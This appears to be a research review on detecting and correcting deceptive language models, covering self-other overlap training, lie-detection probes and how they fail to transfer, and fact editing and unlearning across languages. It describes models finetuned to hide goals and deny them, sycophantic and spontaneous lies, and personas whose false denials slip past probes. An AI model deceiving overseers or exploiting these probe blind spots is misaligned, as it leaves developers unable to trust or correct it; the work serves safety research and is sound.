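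Carauleanu and colleagues also trained a small network to control an agent that earned a reward for luring another agent into a trap. Training for overlap made the agent behave much like one with no reason to deceive. Overlap here meant that the network's activations were similar whether or not the other agent was nearby. A network can achieve that by ignoring the other agent, which prevents deception but would also prevent any help that depends on where the other agent is.

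Critics of self-other overlap raise the same problem for AI assistants. If a user wants a sandwich, the assistant should make one for the user and not for itself, so it has to distinguish the user from itself. In a test of this ability, models trained for self-other overlap had to say where someone else thought an object was, when that person and the model had seen it in different places. Mistral and Gemma still answered every question correctly, and CalmeRys answered 95.2% correctly.

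That is good for usefulness, but it also means the models kept the information they would need to deceive Bob. Even when activations in one layer are similar, later decisions can use different circuits. In Gemma, the average difference between self and other fell from 11 to 7.67 across the attention layers but did not change across the MLP layers.

Later training could also undo the overlap. If a model predicts the same reward when a friend eats a cookie as when it eats one itself, one of the predictions will be wrong, and correcting the error pushes the two representations apart. One proponent replied that other incentives may preserve some overlap, as they seem to in people. A critic argued that human brains probably have special mechanisms that protect the overlap, and that researchers would need to understand these first.

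Supporters see an advantage in training the internal representation, because a model that hides its intentions could pass any test based only on its answers. But if the model has a separate decision process for dealing with people it wants to deceive, training on other situations may not change that process. Carauleanu and colleagues tested the training only on simple stories and in a small simulated environment, and they leave models that conceal their aims for long periods to future work.

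Even a successful version would make a model's treatment of others depend on how it treats itself. A model trained to accept being shut down and to put little value on its own survival might also put little value on people's survival if it used the same decision process for both.

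## Probes and edits that assume one mechanism covers many cases

How well probes and edits generalize depends on how much a model shares between cases. A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to estimate, for example, whether the model is lying. A probe trained on some cases works on others only if the model represents the relevant information the same way in both. An edit changes a model's weights to correct a fact or remove a skill. It affects every use of that fact or skill only if the model has no second copy.

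A probe can transfer between tasks even when an edit does not, because tasks can represent their results in the same form without sharing the circuit that computes them. For example, if a model has separate adders for numbers and months that write their results in the same form, a probe trained to recognise 14 in plain sums would also work on months, but an edit to one adder would not affect the other.

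### How an untested mechanism lowers detection

Imagine a model with two mechanisms for lying, and a probe trained on lies from only one of them. The probe catches 95% of the lies that come from the familiar mechanism and 10% of those that come from the other. If the unfamiliar mechanism produces a share *s* of all lies, the overall detection rate is

0.95 × (1 − *s*) + 0.10 × *s*.

The probe catches 90.75% of all lies if 5% of them come from the unfamiliar mechanism, 78% if 20% do, and 52.5% if 50% do. If the developers draw their test set only from the familiar mechanism, they will measure 95% in all three cases. A larger test set of the same kind would make them more confident in that figure without correcting it.

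Something similar happened with a real lie detector. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.94 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.98 for a 70-billion-parameter one. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score near 0 means the detector ranks them backwards.

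Most of the lies in the test followed an instruction to deceive. Only 271 of 2,979 lies from the smaller model and 122 of 2,928 from the larger one were unprompted, and the detector barely distinguished those from honest answers. A detector that ranked every instructed lie correctly and guessed on the rest would score about 0.95 on the smaller model and 0.98 on the larger one, almost exactly matching the reported results.

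### Truth probes across topics and tasks

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell found that classifiers trained on true and false statements about some subjects also worked on other subjects. Marks and Tegmark found directions in activation space that year that separated true from false statements across several datasets. But Levinstein and Herrmann soon showed that such probes can fail when a statement contains "not".

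*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares Marks and Tegmark's results with those of a classifier that uses only the wording. Probes trained on "larger than" statements about numbers were right about "smaller than" statements 7% of the time in a 13-billion-parameter model and 55% of the time in a 70-billion-parameter one, while the wording classifier was always wrong. The smaller model's probe had therefore learned something close to a pattern in the words, which the new statements reversed, and the larger model's probe did little better than guessing.

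Whether a probe transfers also depends on the layer it reads. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes on layers 4 to 10 were nearly perfect on simple facts but ranked negated facts almost exactly backwards, while probes on middle layers handled both. A probe may therefore fail to transfer because the researcher chose the wrong layer, even if the model has a common representation.

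In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model had answered correctly on seven datasets covering general knowledge, biology and mathematics. The probes transferred between general-knowledge datasets but mostly failed elsewhere, and the directions of most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Probes trained on six of the datasets did not work well on the seventh.

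Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that such failures do not rule out a general truth direction. They tested Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one kind scored above 0.95 on that kind and transferred well to the other four. They scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user, and on cases where the user expects false statements. But a single probe trained on all of these together did well on each.

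The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Ying and colleagues trained their joint probe on examples of every kind of truth in the test, whereas Azizian and colleagues left the target task out of the training data. When Azizian and colleagues included it, their joint probe performed nearly as well as the specialised ones, but no better than a probe made by summing the weights of the seven separate probes. A joint probe may therefore combine several task-specific directions and still miss a kind of lie absent from its training data.

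The general direction may also play no part in how the model answers. Ying and colleagues shifted a smaller Llama model's activations along various truth directions while it answered factual questions. Most domain-specific directions increased the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one, while the general direction reduced it. All the effects were small, but they suggest that a direction useful for monitoring a model can still be poor for controlling it.

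Transfer can also change during training. In the 70-billion-parameter model, probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies before post-training and 0.62 after.

### Deception probes across kinds of lie

Many deception probes learn from instruction pairs. The model receives the same factual statement twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to deceive, and the probe learns to tell the two apart. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested such probes on ten deception datasets with Google's Gemma 2 9B. The standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. Choosing the single best instruction pair raised this to 0.721, and choosing the best pair for each dataset raised it to 0.797.

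That last figure is optimistic, because the researchers chose the pairs after seeing the results. But for nine of the ten datasets, a probe trained directly on the dataset scored at least 0.993 on its held-out examples. The activations therefore contained the information, but it was hard to find without examples of that kind of lie.

Probes can transfer better in one direction than in the other. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared lies that Llama-3.1-70B told on instruction with spontaneous lies, which it told because a scenario gave it an incentive. Probes trained on spontaneous lies had a balanced accuracy of 0.980 on instructed ones, while probes trained on instructed lies reached 0.893 on spontaneous ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers, so guessing gives 0.5.

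Probes that also had to identify the type of lie did much worse. After training on instructed lies, they correctly labelled only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. The directions for instructed and spontaneous lies had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, so they partly overlap. Instructed lies are easier to collect, but spontaneous lies matter more in deployment, so developers most need transfer from instructed to spontaneous lies, which is weaker than transfer the other way.

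Lies that come from training are even harder to detect. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) finetuned 13 models to have a hidden behavior and deny it. They checked the models' written reasoning for evidence that the models knew the denials were false. A standard instruction-pair probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on prompted lies and 0.52 on these denials. A probe that read the model's answer to "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A classifier based on the model's answers to unrelated questions fell from 0.85 to 0.50.

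Finetuning does not explain all of these drops. When Cooney and colleagues used a prompt to make an ordinary model hide the user's gender, the instruction-pair probe and the unrelated questions still did poorly. The "did you lie?" probe did well on the prompted version, so finetuning is a more likely cause of that probe's drop. Cooney and colleagues also found an error in how an influential 2025 study set its threshold. Correcting it lowered the share of lies detected at a 1% false-alarm rate from at least 96% to 73.2%.

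The best evidence that broad training helps comes from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. They trained larger probes on up to 152,980 transcripts from 28 sources. In nearly all of these, the conversation itself showed whether a statement was false. They tested the probes on eight models finetuned to deny a hidden goal, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two, and 0.63 on the last. The median was 0.908, whereas no probe in Cooney and colleagues' study had a median above 0.75 on that study's trained models.

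This transfer is impressive because the same denial could be true for one model and false for another. But asking the model whether it had told the truth, and comparing its probabilities for the two replies, gave a median of 0.913, so the probes may rely on information the model can already express.

The probes also missed denials when a different persona was active. One model had learned a hidden goal that applied only to some customers. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the probe caught 94% of its false denials to those customers but only 2% of its denials to the others. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona talking to the other customers may not "believe" it has the goal. If so, the probe is working correctly, but its result for that persona doesn't show whether the model as a whole has the goal, which is what the developer wants to know.

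### Wording that looks like transfer

A high score on a new dataset shows transfer only if the probe could not have used some other clue. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models play 15 characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. Most of the earlier probes they tested scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. However, every false answer followed a character prompt and every true one followed the assistant prompt, so the probes could have been detecting the type of prompt instead of the lie.

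When the researchers placed both answers after the same character prompt, one probe's score fell from 0.901 to 0.328. Further tests showed that many probes tracked whether an answer followed instructions or was likely in context. The researchers then trained a new probe on data that included cases where following the instruction meant giving a false answer, and it scored 0.976. So a common representation was available, and the training examples determined whether a probe detected it.

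A similar problem affects lies in which a model falsely denies knowing an answer. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) used Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers from four open models. In the dataset containing these denials, the benchmark's standard probe scored 0.12 on Llama's lies, although a probe on a middle layer ranked them well.

A rule that flagged every denial of knowledge would have scored 0.916 without reading any activations. When Al Zami and colleagues compared only lies and honest answers with identical wording, their three main directions for deceptive characters did no better than random directions in two of the four models. None of the six detectors they tested caught half of the lies in any model, even when each was allowed to flag 1% of the honest answers in each dataset.

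Probes may transfer more easily across languages. *Rift* (2026) reports that probes trained on English lies detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUROC of 1.0, even when the prompts had matching lengths. But the models had at most 3.8 billion parameters, and all the lies were instructed. The result supports a common representation of instructed lies across languages, but it isn't evidence that other kinds of lie share that representation.

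### Edits in another language or phrasing

Models often fail to use knowledge from one language in another, and edits often fail to carry over too. *CLM-Bench* (Hu, Zhou and Xiao, 2026) replaced facts in Llama3-8B with false ones using MEMIT, a method that changes MLP weights to insert many facts at once. After 1,000 edits in Chinese, the model scored 63% on the new facts in Chinese and 20% in English. After 1,000 edits in English, it scored 75% in English, but 39% when the researchers rephrased the questions.

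The 20% may not indicate even partial transfer. The score counts matching tokens, and another method, PMET, also scored about 20% in English when the edits were in English, so an edit with almost no effect could get a similar score.

Chinese and English edits changed the model's activations in nearly orthogonal directions. Editing in both languages at once produced roughly the sum of the two changes and worked about as well in each language as editing in that language alone. This is consistent with the model storing a separate copy of each fact for each language. It is also consistent with a single copy that each language reaches by its own route, if the editing method changed only the routes.

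Unlearning, which trains a model to stop giving certain answers, transfers more between some languages. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2.5-7B facts about invented authors in one language, then trained it to forget some of them in the same language or another. The table shows the model's score on those facts, tested in the language it learned them in, and the change in percentage points.

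| Learned in | Score before | Unlearned in same language | In English | In German | In Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | – | −17 | −7 |
| German | 90 | −86 | −41 | – | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −95 | −55 | −29 | −17 |
| Russian | 95 | −90 | −10 | −11 | −6 |
| Chinese | 82 | −77 | 0 | +2 | – |

Unlearning in English removed much of what the model had learned in German or Turkish, but unlearning in German removed little of what it had learned in English. The three languages share an alphabet, which may matter more here than language family, since Turkish is unrelated to English and Russian is distantly related.

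Other studies find the same pattern but interpret it differently. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) describes unlearning as mostly specific to one language, with some transfer between similar languages such as English and French. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) finds that transfer is uneven in three model families and often weaker across scripts. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) takes the partial transfer as evidence that languages share a representation of facts, and reports that unlearning in several languages together works better.

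Xiang and colleagues' analysis of the layers suggests how both interpretations could be right. Unlearning mainly changed the later layers, which produce the output, and largely preserved the early layers, where the languages have similar representations. They conclude that unlearning mostly suppresses answers rather than erasing the knowledge. If so, weak transfer is poor evidence of a second copy, because the training may not have changed the first.

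### Damage from editing shared parts

If a model uses the same part for several tasks, changing it for one task can harm the others. For "twenty months after October", Llama-3.1-8B often adds correctly but fails to convert the total into June. Retraining its 28 adding neurons to fix this might teach the model to answer June by changing the total, which could also make its plain sums and its answers about hours wrong.

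Choosing parts by their importance to one task does not prevent this, because circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks are rarely specific to one task. Li and Subramani list model editing and safety interventions among the affected applications.

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the damage grew with the number of edits. They asked Llama3-8B unrelated questions in Chinese and measured how closely its answers matched those from before the Chinese edits. The match was 100% after one edit, 90% after ten, 78% after 100 and 65% after 1,000. Unrelated answers in English still matched 92% after the 1,000 Chinese edits. AlphaEdit, a method designed to protect other knowledge, preserved only 2% of the unrelated Chinese answers after 1,000 Chinese edits, and the edits themselves scored 2%.

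This damage does not prove that the edited and unrelated facts share a computation, because facts in superposition can use the same weights for separate computations, and an edit to those weights would disturb them all. Developers therefore have to check for side effects even on tasks that seem unrelated.

### What a developer should check first

The most useful evidence about a lie-detecting probe comes from leaving one kind of lie out of training and then testing the probe on it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested lie detectors this way on four language models. Access to more of a model's layers did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lie, though larger probes continued to help. Probes with access to more layers therefore still need to be tested on varied cases.

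The developer should report the detection rate for each kind of lie separately, at the threshold it plans to use, because an average can hide a complete failure on a rare kind. The test should also include true and false answers that have the same wording and follow the same prompt. The developer should repeat the test on the final model, since post-training can change how well a probe transfers.

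The amount of evidence needed depends on the claim. Cooney and colleagues consider it plausible that lie detectors can be one useful tool among many in an audit, which they call the weak hope. They consider the strong hope, that lie detectors can support claims such as a 95% probability that a model does not believe it has a certain goal, far out of reach.

The strong hope is demanding. In the worked example, the probe catches at least 90% of all lies only if the unfamiliar mechanism produces no more than 5.9% of them. Tests on familiar lies cannot show that this condition holds. The developer would need evidence about how the model produces lies in general, such as interventions showing that the same representation affects its answers in many settings.

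Editing a fact requires the strongest test of reuse, which is to retrain the part of the network thought to be shared on one use of the fact and check whether other uses change as predicted. Those uses should include rephrased questions, questions in other languages, the reverse question, and two-step questions that need the fact in the second step. If they all change and unrelated answers don't, one edit may be enough. If some don't change, the developer would have to edit the fact in every form that matters and test unrelated abilities after each batch of edits.
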